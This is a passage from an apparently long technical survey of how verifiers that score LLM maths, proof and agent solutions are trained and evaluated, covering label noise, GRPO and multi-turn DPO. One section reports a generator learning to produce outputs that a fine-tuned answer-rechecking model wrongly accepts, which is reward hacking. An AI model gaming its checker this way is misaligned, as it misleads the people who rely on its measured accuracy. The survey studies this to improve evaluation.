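where V is the verifier, V\* is the copy of the model that sees the reference solution y\*, and D (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities are. The last term is the ordinary reward for correct verdicts. The verifier learns on feedback that it writes itself, so it gets practice at continuing from its own words.

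The table shows Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy after up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision. "Rarely solved" means Qwen3-8B succeeded in under a fifth of 32 attempts, and "never solved" means it failed all 32.

| Set-up | Maths, rarely solved | Maths, never solved | Science, rarely solved | Science, never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 20.6 | – | 11.4 | 2.1 |
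| Qwen3-8B with trained verifier | 27.4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 17.8 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 8.9 |

The smaller model gets many revisions, so comparing it with the larger model involves unequal compute, and the comparison with the untrained verifier is fairer. Among simpler kinds of training, fine-tuning on feedback written by the copy gave no improvement, and rewarding only correct verdicts gave little. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained with the full method reached 26.4% on the rarely solved maths problems, almost as high as the 8-billion-parameter one.

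To measure the effect of feedback separately from that of verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true label. Feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on the rarely solved problems by 5.2 points over a message stating only that the solution was wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier raised it by another 3.2 points. Training also improved the verdicts. At the same acceptance rate, solutions accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct as those accepted by the untrained one. But the method needs a reference solution for every training problem, and many agent tasks have only pass/fail tests.

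### A verifier that runs code

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that works over several rounds and checks each solution in two directions. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the last. The backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it satisfies every condition in the problem. In each direction, the model plans what to check, works through the plan, runs Python where a calculation needs it, and ends with "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True".

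The team sampled eight solutions to each question for training data and dropped questions where all eight were right or all were wrong. A language model then wrote checks in both directions, and the team kept those whose verdict matched the outcome label. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 of these checks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 50,000 more samples, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The loss excluded Python's output, because the model doesn't write it.

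These are the best-of-128 results, in per cent. Gaokao is China's university entrance exam, and AIME is an American competition.

| Verifier | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an outcome verifier | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step verifier | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
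| AgentV-RL, from Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline claim is a 25.2-point lead over earlier outcome verifiers on MATH-500, where its method scores 79.0% and Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scores 53.8%. But Qwen3-4B with only a prompt beats Skywork by 18.6 points, so the new method accounts for the remaining 6.6. The step verifier is still ahead on GSM8K. The apparently large lead on AIME comes from a test of only 30 problems.

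Each full check takes 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds on average, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. The base model could check every solution three times within the same number of tokens, and repeated checks usually help, so some of the 6.6 points might come from the extra computation. Training seems to matter too, since accuracy rose when the team fine-tuned the two-direction verifier and rose again with reinforcement learning.

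### Trained verifiers for proofs

A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the labels usually have to come from experts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with a DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier lists flaws and gives a score s′, and its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score.

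This reward also doesn't penalize the verifier for inventing flaws, as long as its score is right. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert grades of the verifier's criticisms, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. This is weak evidence that the criticisms improved, because the same model graded them during training and in this evaluation. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward on their maths problems, with GPT-5.2 as the grader, and saw little effect.

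The meta-verifier also let the system label new proofs without human help in the last two rounds of training. The system checked each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it found. The final generator, trained with the verifier's scores as its reward, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. That result required up to 64 checks on each of many proofs.

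In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training teaches a verifier to follow the mathematics. Before training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model given one prompt accepted almost every valid proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were valid. Reinforcement learning on about 3,000 labelled proofs raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 37 to 69. A stricter prompt achieved the same score without training, and training with that prompt lowered the score to 65.

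The team also gave the verifier problems with numerical answers, where the right answer is known. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the noise. They suspect that the verifier mostly learned to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications. Such shortcuts can work well on the test proofs from the same dataset, where a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a row of three hyphens was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

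A later result is more favourable to training. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations of university-level proofs. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs because the annotated ones were mostly wrong and would have taught the verifier to reject too many proofs. On held-out proofs, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones was 82.1, well above the score of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

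That verifier accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks accept it, and this rule may explain much of the gain. On another set of proofs, the untrained base model accepted 95% of valid proofs but also 61% of invalid ones, for a score of 55. If its checks were independent, requiring eight out of eight to accept would let through only 2% of invalid proofs and still accept 67% of valid ones, for a score of about 80. In practice the checks would make many of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller. Even so, a fair test of the training would have to apply the same rule to the untrained model.

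Formal proof checkers could reduce the need for experts. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It labels a proof correct if a Lean version passes this check and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. It trains a 4-billion-parameter verifier on 10,264 proofs labeled this way.

### Is training needed at all?

Several results from 2026 suggest that good prompts can replace some of the training. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that better prompts let Qwen3.5-35B judge competition proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap models matched the accuracy of frontier ones when given a reference solution. However, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20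 frontier models and found that none reached expert-level agreement.

For agents, the strongest case against training comes from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. An ordinary prompted judge reads a trajectory and writes a score, say from 1 to 5. Suppose it gives one trajectory a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another 60% and 40%. It will most likely write 5 for both. Kwok and colleagues use the probabilities themselves, which give averages of 4.9 and 4.6. Their full score is

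R = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) · φ(v_g)

where v_g is one of G possible scores, φ(v_g) is its numerical value, C is the number of criteria and K is the number of repeated checks. With one check, one criterion, and only YES (worth 1) and NO (worth 0) as possible scores, this becomes the YES/NO formula.

The main experiments on agents use 20 possible scores, eight repeats and three criteria: whether the trajectory meets the task's requirements, whether its output is right, and whether its logs are free of errors. The model reads two trajectories at a time. Each trajectory is first compared with two others, appearing first in one prompt and second in the other because models often favour one position. The trajectories that do best are then compared with all the rest, and the one with the highest average result is chosen.

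The verifier in the coding experiments was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than the agents it judged. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues, and MedAgentBench has tasks with simulated patient records.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Pass@1 | Selected | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
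| SWE-bench Verified | 1 each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| MedAgentBench | 5 from Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 | – |

The verifier recovered 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. This amounts to only three more tasks on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the verifier solved seven more tasks out of 500 than always choosing Opus 4.5, which would have solved 76.8%. The gain was much larger with a weaker agent and 20 candidates per Terminal-Bench task, where comparing every pair of candidates raised the success rate from 52.6% to 67.4%.

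Kwok and colleagues argue that trained verifiers often generalise poorly, but they compared their method with trained verifiers only in robotics, where the task was to judge which of two videos showed a robot making more progress. Their method, using a prompted 35-billion-parameter model, was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best trained verifier, which had 8 billion parameters. The same large model was right only 70.8% of the time with ordinary scores, so the method's advantage came from its fine-grained scoring with repeated checks. This scoring also improved the trained verifier, reducing its average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

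### When training would be worth it

Training can help most where a prompted judge makes the same mistake every time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that extra votes remove a judge's random variation but not its consistent errors. In one case from Kwok and colleagues, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query. One tested its version properly, while the other tested its version only against an altered copy of the database and failed the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably identified the difference but described it as minor. An ordinary judge gave the two equal scores in 88 of 100 trials, and the fine-grained method still ranked the failed attempt higher in 23. Training on outcome labels for many such trajectories could teach a verifier how much this kind of flaw matters.

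Another reason to train a verifier is that it costs less to run. With eight repeats and three criteria, each comparison takes 24 prompts. Five candidates make ten pairs, so choosing one takes up to 240 prompts, each containing two whole trajectories. A trained YES/NO verifier reads each of the five trajectories once. For someone with thousands of similar tasks, the savings could soon exceed the cost of training. The fine-grained method also needs token probabilities, which the providers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't release. Kwok and colleagues get around this by passing GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini for scoring, which adds another model to run.

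A convincing comparison would test one base model as a verifier twice, once with a carefully chosen prompt and once after training on labelled trajectories. Both versions would choose from the same candidates, using the same fine-grained scoring and the same number of tokens. In the Terminal-Bench experiment with GPT-5.5, the prompted verifier gained three tasks over pass@1, and perfect selection would have gained eight, so a trained verifier would need to gain at least four to beat the prompted one.

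## Why were these methods developed on single-turn maths and code?

Early work on trained verifiers, from Cobbe and colleagues in 2021 to V-STaR in 2024, used maths problems and short programs that a model answers in one turn. Since late 2024, researchers have also trained verifiers on the trajectories of coding agents. Hosseini and colleagues had suggested that V-STaR could help with many kinds of problem, and the only condition they named was correctness feedback during training. Maths and code met that condition easily and had several other advantages.

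### What the method needs, and what only made it easier

The biggest advantage of maths and code was that solutions could be labelled automatically. A script can compare a final answer with the key, or run a program's tests, in a moment. If a person had spent one minute on each of the roughly 359,000 GSM8K solutions, labelling them would have taken about 6,000 hours. Automatic labelling was very convenient but not essential. The method needs many labels, one for every training attempt, but they could also come from experts or from a check of the end state.

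A maths solution is also self-contained, so a verifier can judge it from the problem and the text alone. An agent may say in its final message that it issued a refund when the refund never went through, and a verifier couldn't detect this from the message alone. It would need evidence such as the payment system's replies, which can appear anywhere in the trajectory and don't have to fit in one answer.

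In single-turn maths and code, all candidates answer the same prompt, so it is easy to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. Only preference training such as DPO needs these pairs. A classifier can reduce its loss partly by learning which problems are hard, which doesn't help it choose among answers to one problem. Training on pairs avoids this because both solutions in a pair answer the same problem. At test time, every verifier design needs several attempts at the same task.

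Sampling another maths solution takes computing time but has no side effects. An agent that buys plane tickets can't make 16 attempts and then use a verifier to pick one, because it would already have bought 16 tickets. Best-of-k on whole attempts therefore requires an environment that can be copied or reset, such as a fresh copy of a code repository for each attempt.

Success rates matter too. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one success and one failure is

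1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A verifier needs examples of both success and failure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include both over 99.9% of the time, but this falls to 15% if its chance is 1% or 99%. GSM8K suited the models of the time well, as LLaMA-7B got about half of its solutions right. Long tasks can be much less suitable. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an untrained Qwen3-4B solved none of 500 Sudoku games and one of 500 Minesweeper games. When a model rarely succeeds, the successful examples can come from people, as some did in V-STaR, or from stronger models.

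The remaining reason was that benchmarks already existed. GSM8K and MBPP came with training problems, answers or tests, and published scores to beat. Using them was purely a convenience, and it may have made labelling look easier than it is. V-STaR's MATH test, for instance, included only plain numbers as answers, which are the easiest to match automatically.

### How often automatic labels are wrong

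Programs that compare maths answers with an answer key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on one harder dataset. The share of right answers accepted also depends heavily on a checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the key.

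A matching answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this example for one of six types of flawed solution that reach the right answer. In the type they call a "miracle step", the answer appears without a derivation. The model may partly remember these answers. When it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with the other types.

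Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions that their 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. Flawed reasoning is probably less common on ordinary questions, because the team picked these to elicit it.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step. They found that flawed solutions with right answers were more common on harder benchmarks and persisted when a 72-billion-parameter outcome verifier chose among up to 256 candidates. Such solutions also inflate the pass@k ceiling. When Mang and colleagues counted only solutions whose reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro judged sound, their model's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 26.7%, 31.2 points lower than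 the score based on answers alone.

Code labels tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong solutions, because a few tests can't cover every input. MBPP, the dataset V-STaR used, averages 3.1 tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared these tests with an extended set that adds about 105 per task. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had five coding agents write difficult tests for AtCoder, a programming contest site, and confirmed each bug against independent solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took bug fixes that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and resubmitted them to an official contest judge with more tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the effect of adding generated tests to its own problems.

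| Tests | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, original tests (Zhang) | Passing programs that fail the extra tests | 15.3% |
| AtCoder, official tests (Xie and colleagues) | Accepted human-written programs with a confirmed bug | At least 4.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (*Precise Debugging Benchmark*) | Passing bug fixes that the official judge rejects | 1.9% |
| Original tests, then with generated tests (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*) | Wrong programs that pass | 8.3%, then 2.1% |

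The last row gives shares of wrong programs, while the others give shares of passing ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Added tests can also reject correct programs, and in the last study the generated tests did so on 134 of 257 problems.

A program that fails an extra test isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were actually wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. By this count, roughly 7% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

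### What wrong labels teach a verifier

Direct measurements of how these errors affect a trained verifier seem to be lacking, but the training objective gives a good idea. Suppose that errors are random, with a share a of wrong solutions labelled correct and a share b of right ones labelled incorrect. A verifier that has learned to predict the labels perfectly will give a solution with a true probability p of being right the score

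score = a + (1 − a − b) · p

Gupta and Joshi use the same relation for noisy rewards. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.14, a solution that is certainly right scores 0.86 and one that is certainly wrong scores 0.05. The scores don't match the true probabilities, but the ranking stays the same as long as a + b is below 1. With enough data, random errors should therefore do little harm to best-of-k.

Labelling errors are often systematic. If the tests for a sorting task never include an empty list, every program that crashes on an empty list can still be labelled "correct", and the verifier learns to ignore the crash. In Zhang's main experiment, the model wrote programs in groups of eight per task. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests. Every pair built from such a group would teach a DPO verifier to prefer a program that failed the extra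 tests. In maths, a checker that accepts answers only in minutes could teach the verifier to give low scores to equivalent answers in hours. If the same checker also grades the verifier's final choices, these learned errors will raise the verifier's measured score, so the evaluation won't reveal them.

Experiments on generators suggest that moderate rates of label error do limited damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced up to 30% of the answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer, and in most settings the trained model did nearly as well as with a clean key. Gupta and Joshi put the average loss in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) at 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 points when all were wrong, although the title suggests the opposite result. Zhang's generators trained on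 the weak MBPP tests finished only 0.2 points behind those trained on the extra tests, but the models were small and the training was short. Label errors could harm a verifier more than a generator, since a verifier's whole task is to reproduce the labels.

### When the checker trains the generator directly

Reinforcement learning lets the generator itself learn from its wrong solutions, which V-STaR used only for the verifier. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the answer checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. Each solution then gets an advantage:

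Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore needs both right and wrong solutions to the same problem, as DPO does to form its pairs.

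According to Gupta and Joshi, the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in 2025. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes STaR and the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues as forerunners of the approach, because they already sampled many solutions and evaluated them with an outside signal. The new approach replaced the learned reward model, a trained scorer used in earlier reinforcement learning, with a checker.

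GRPO also removed a possible source of verifiers. The older method, PPO, trains a value function to predict the reward a solution will earn, and this function can also serve as a verifier. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it has no value function, as Sareen and colleagues point out.

A learned verifier is still needed when the model is deployed, because without an answer key the checker can't choose among candidate solutions. Reinforcement learning also produces the verifier's training data, since it already labels every solution. Sareen and colleagues trained a combined generator and verifier this way. With 512 samples per problem on MATH-500, it was 4% more accurate than an ordinary RL-trained model prompted to judge its own answers.

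Sometimes the checker is also available when the model is in use. Lean can check a new formal proof, and a programmer may already have good tests. A trained verifier is less useful in these cases, though it could still help choose among programs that all pass weak tests.

Researchers have also used learned models to check answers during training. Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. The generator averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. Fine-tuning the rechecking model made it more accurate on a fixed test set, but the generator learned to produce outputs that it wrongly accepted, and averaged only 55.6%. These models compare an answer with the answer key, which is easier than judging a solution without one.

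Mang and colleagues used a learned model to catch flawed reasoning that the answer checker misses. The model scored each solution's reasoning against a list of criteria for that problem, and training with these scores raised pass@1024 for soundly reasoned solutions on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 62.6%. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write the criteria and to judge the results, which could favour the method, but a human check found no such bias.

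Automatic checkers can also reward individual moves in a multi-turn task. Yuan and colleagues used solver programs to score every move in Sudoku, Minesweeper and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban during training, then had the model play without them. It solved 80.6% of the Sudoku games, compared with 29.0% for a model rewarded only for finished games. The method needs a reliable solver, but in most multi-turn tasks a program can at best check the end state.

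## What changes when a solution takes many turns?

V-STaR assumes that the generator writes the whole solution alone. In a multi-turn task, the environment or a user writes part of the trajectory, and their replies depend partly on chance and on facts the agent can't see. Researchers can still sample attempts, label them and train on the labels, but the mathematics behind the DPO verifier no longer holds in general, and each labelled attempt takes far more resources to produce.

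### The task as a decision process

To change a booking, an airline's agent might ask for the customer number, look up the booking, offer some flights and make the change. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes agent tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent sees only part of that state. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model for flight bookings, where the agent learns what is in the database only by querying it.

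| Symbol | Name | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Task | The customer's request |
| eₜ | State of the environment | The booking database |
| aₜ | Action | A message to the customer or a database query |
| oₜ | Observation | The customer's reply or the query's result |
| sₜ | History | Everything the agent has seen and done before turn t |
| u | Outcome | 1 if the right change is in the database at the end, otherwise 0 |

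At turn t, the agent picks action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The environment moves to state eₜ and returns observation oₜ with probability P(oₜ | eₜ, aₜ). The action and the observation then join the history. The trajectory τ contains all the actions and observations in order, and its probability is

P(τ | x) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(oₜ | eₜ, aₜ)

The agent controls only the π factors, whereas a single-turn solution consists of a single π factor. The reward also comes late. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, it is 0 at every turn before the last, and at the last turn it is 1 for success or 0 for failure.

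### Attempts at the same task soon diverge

Two solutions to a maths problem answer the same prompt, so any difference in outcome comes from what the generator wrote, but two agent runs on the same task share a history only briefly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs by three models on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Runs on the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at normal settings and the 56th at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness from word choice but doesn't quite do so in practice.

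In two runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then guessed the right file and searched only there, but it put the method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. In the other, it searched the whole directory, studied more of the code, and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference in wording, which is plausible but hard to establish from one pair of runs. Large differences between runs are common, though. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

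Some of the difference between runs is luck. For example, one customer has the booking code ready and another can't find it, although the agent asked both in the same words. This luck doesn't matter when choosing among finished runs, because a run that succeeded by luck still completed the task. It does matter when a training method uses the outcome to determine which actions were good.

### Observations stay in the input but not in the loss

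A verifier needs to read the observations, because they show whether the booking really changed, but a verifier trained with DPO should not learn to write them. The usual rule, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, is to compute the loss on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, but not on tool results or retrieved passages. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, note that earlier attempts to use DPO on data containing tool output had treated that output as the model's own text.

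The DPO score is a ratio of two probabilities, one from the verifier and one from the reference model. If both models used the environment's true probabilities P for the observations, those terms would cancel. But each model can only estimate the probability of a tool's output, and the two estimates differ, so including them adds noise to the score. The noise can be large because a test log may be much longer than the command that produced it.

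When a verifier leaves out the observations, an observation can affect its score only through the actions that follow it. If the agent's last command fails and the run ends there, the error message has no effect on the score. A classifier or a YES/NO verifier avoids this problem because it takes the entire trajectory as input and its loss covers only the verdict.

### Why likelihood is a poor score for a trajectory

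Hosseini and colleagues ranked maths solutions by raw likelihood, which favours short texts. This bias can be much larger when a solution takes many turns. Suppose one agent gives up after 4 turns and another fixes the bug in 20, and that each action has a log-likelihood of −15. The totals are −60 and −300, so the agent that gave up ranks higher. If training changed only the longer run's likelihood, it would have to raise the log-likelihood of each action by more than 12 on average to reverse the order.

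*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an example of how small differences add up. An untrained model assigned a trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but over whole successful trajectories, the trained model's log-likelihood was about 228 higher than the untrained model's.

Averaging scores over turns removes the direct effect of length, but then one fatal action among 20 barely changes the result. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested several ways of combining scores across turns, using five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. They measured the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores based on token probabilities had an AUC below 0.5 in 91 of 240 cases. For Qwen3.5-9B on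 telephone support tasks, averaging the turns gave an AUC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. Some of this variation is noise because the samples were small, with as few as 50 tasks in a set. Even so, there was little basis for choosing a rule in advance.

Two other studies found similarly weak results. Oh and colleagues got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.65 from the average likelihood of actions by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on customer service tasks. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small coding models in three environments. Token probabilities gave AUCs from 0.45 to 0.70. A simple classifier trained to predict outcomes from the model's internal activations at each action reached 0.65 to 0.84.

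A score can also look useful only because it tracks length. In *WorldBench* (2026), success generally fell as trajectories got longer for all nine models tested. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) predicted the success of individual steps from the step number and the amount of text alone, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Once the effects of these two were removed, the untrained models' stated confidence had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.53. Training on outcomes raised these AUCs to between 0.63 and 0.81.

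These comparisons don't directly test whether a DPO-trained verifier could rank several attempts at one task, because most are between attempts at different tasks and the likelihoods come from models without verifier training. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) compared attempts at the same task, but not by likelihood. They turned each action and observation into a list of numbers with a fixed text encoder, then trained simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs of a task. On other runs of that task, the best classifiers had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.95. The actions and observations therefore contain information about the outcome, but a system choosing among new attempts normally has no labelled runs of the same task to learn from.

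### DPO over many turns

In a single turn, DPO works because the term β log Z(x) is the same for both solutions in a pair and cancels. In a multi-turn task, each turn has its own such term, W(sₜ) = β log Z(sₜ). This term, called the value of the state, measures how good the agent's prospects are at that point. Two trajectories have the same W at the start, but not after their histories diverge.

Xiong and colleagues worked out what remains. At the last turn, the outcome u equals β times the log ratio for the final action, plus W(s_T). At each earlier turn, the same sum equals the average of W(sₜ₊₁) over all the replies the environment might give. Adding up the turns gives

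u = β Σ log [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] + W(s₁) + Σ [W(sₜ₊₁) − average of W(sₜ₊₁)]

The log ratios describe the agent's own actions, and W(s₁) cancels within a pair. The final sum measures luck, which is how much each reply improved or worsened the agent's prospects compared with the average reply.

If the history determines every reply, there is no luck and this sum is zero. Python running the same program on the same data is close to this case. Xiong and colleagues then use a loss they call M-DPO, which is the ordinary DPO loss with log ratios summed over the agent's actions:

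R(τ) = β Σ log [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

loss = −log σ( R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻) )

They used it to train generators that solve maths problems by writing and running Python. The accuracy of Gemma-1.1-it-7B rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, and by about five points to 51.2% on MATH. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemma 1.1, but later work still uses losses of this form.

When an agent talks with people, their replies are random, and this biases the M-DPO loss. Suppose the value of the state is 0.8 if a customer finds the booking code and 0.2 if not, and that both are equally likely. The average is 0.5, so luck adds 0.3 when the customer finds the code and subtracts 0.3 when they don't. If the agent succeeds in the first case and fails in the second, the outcomes differ by 1, and 0.6 of that comes from the customer. M-DPO has no term for luck, so it attributes the whole difference to the agent's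 actions. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate model to estimate the values and correcting for luck in the loss, but they left this for future work.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, took another approach, called DMPO. Ordinary DPO limits how far the agent's choices in each state can move from the reference model's. DMPO instead limits the change in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action. This makes Z the same everywhere. It still doesn't cancel when one trajectory has more turns than the other, so DMPO also normalises for length. The resulting loss multiplies each action's log ratio by

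φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

where T is the number of turns, t counts from 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ten turns, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the tenth 0.06. This may suit an agent that needs to learn a good start. It seems a poor fit for a verifier, because a mistake in the last action can ruin a run that had gone well until then.

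Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with DPO on simulated shopping, science and household tasks. The preferred examples were expert runs, and the rejected ones were often repetitive or meaningless. DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, but only by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO's largest lead was 0.041. DMPO's clearest advantage was that its results held up as the rejected runs got longer, while DPO's fell quickly.

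Shi and colleagues call DMPO an approximation, since no loss of this kind can be exact in every changing environment. *SDPO* (2025) argues that DMPO's length normalisation lacks a rigorous proof. For dialogues, it instead compares segments with equal numbers of turns, so that the Z terms cancel. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still uses DMPO to train agents on command-line tasks.

The bias from random replies may not matter much in practice. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a scoring model with a multi-turn DPO loss on action tokens only, and used its scores to help train an agent. In one test, SOTOPIA, the agent pursues a private goal in conversation with another language model. The method raised goal completion there by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. But the agent also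 received direct rewards for outcomes, so these results don't show how accurate the scores were.

All these methods were designed to train agents. Someone who only needs a verifier can avoid the problem by training a classifier or a YES/NO model, which predicts the outcome from the finished trajectory, including the replies. Its loss is valid no matter how random the replies are.

### Long tasks and mixed outcomes

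If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 independent steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Real agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that repaired half of its mistakes would have an effective success rate of 97.5% per step and a 60% chance of finishing.

A long run isn't necessarily a bad one, partly because an agent can recover from its errors. *DeployBench* (2026), which has agents install and run research software, found that trajectory length was a weak indicator of success when comparing models. GPT-5.3-Codex took fewer steps than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and did better, but how agents recovered from errors was more informative than how many steps they took. In failed runs, agents spent less time inspecting the environment and more time repeating the same installation steps.

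Low success rates also make it harder to collect training data, because attempts at the same task are less likely to include both successes and failures. The table shows the probability that 16 attempts include both, calculated as 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds under the simple model without recovery.

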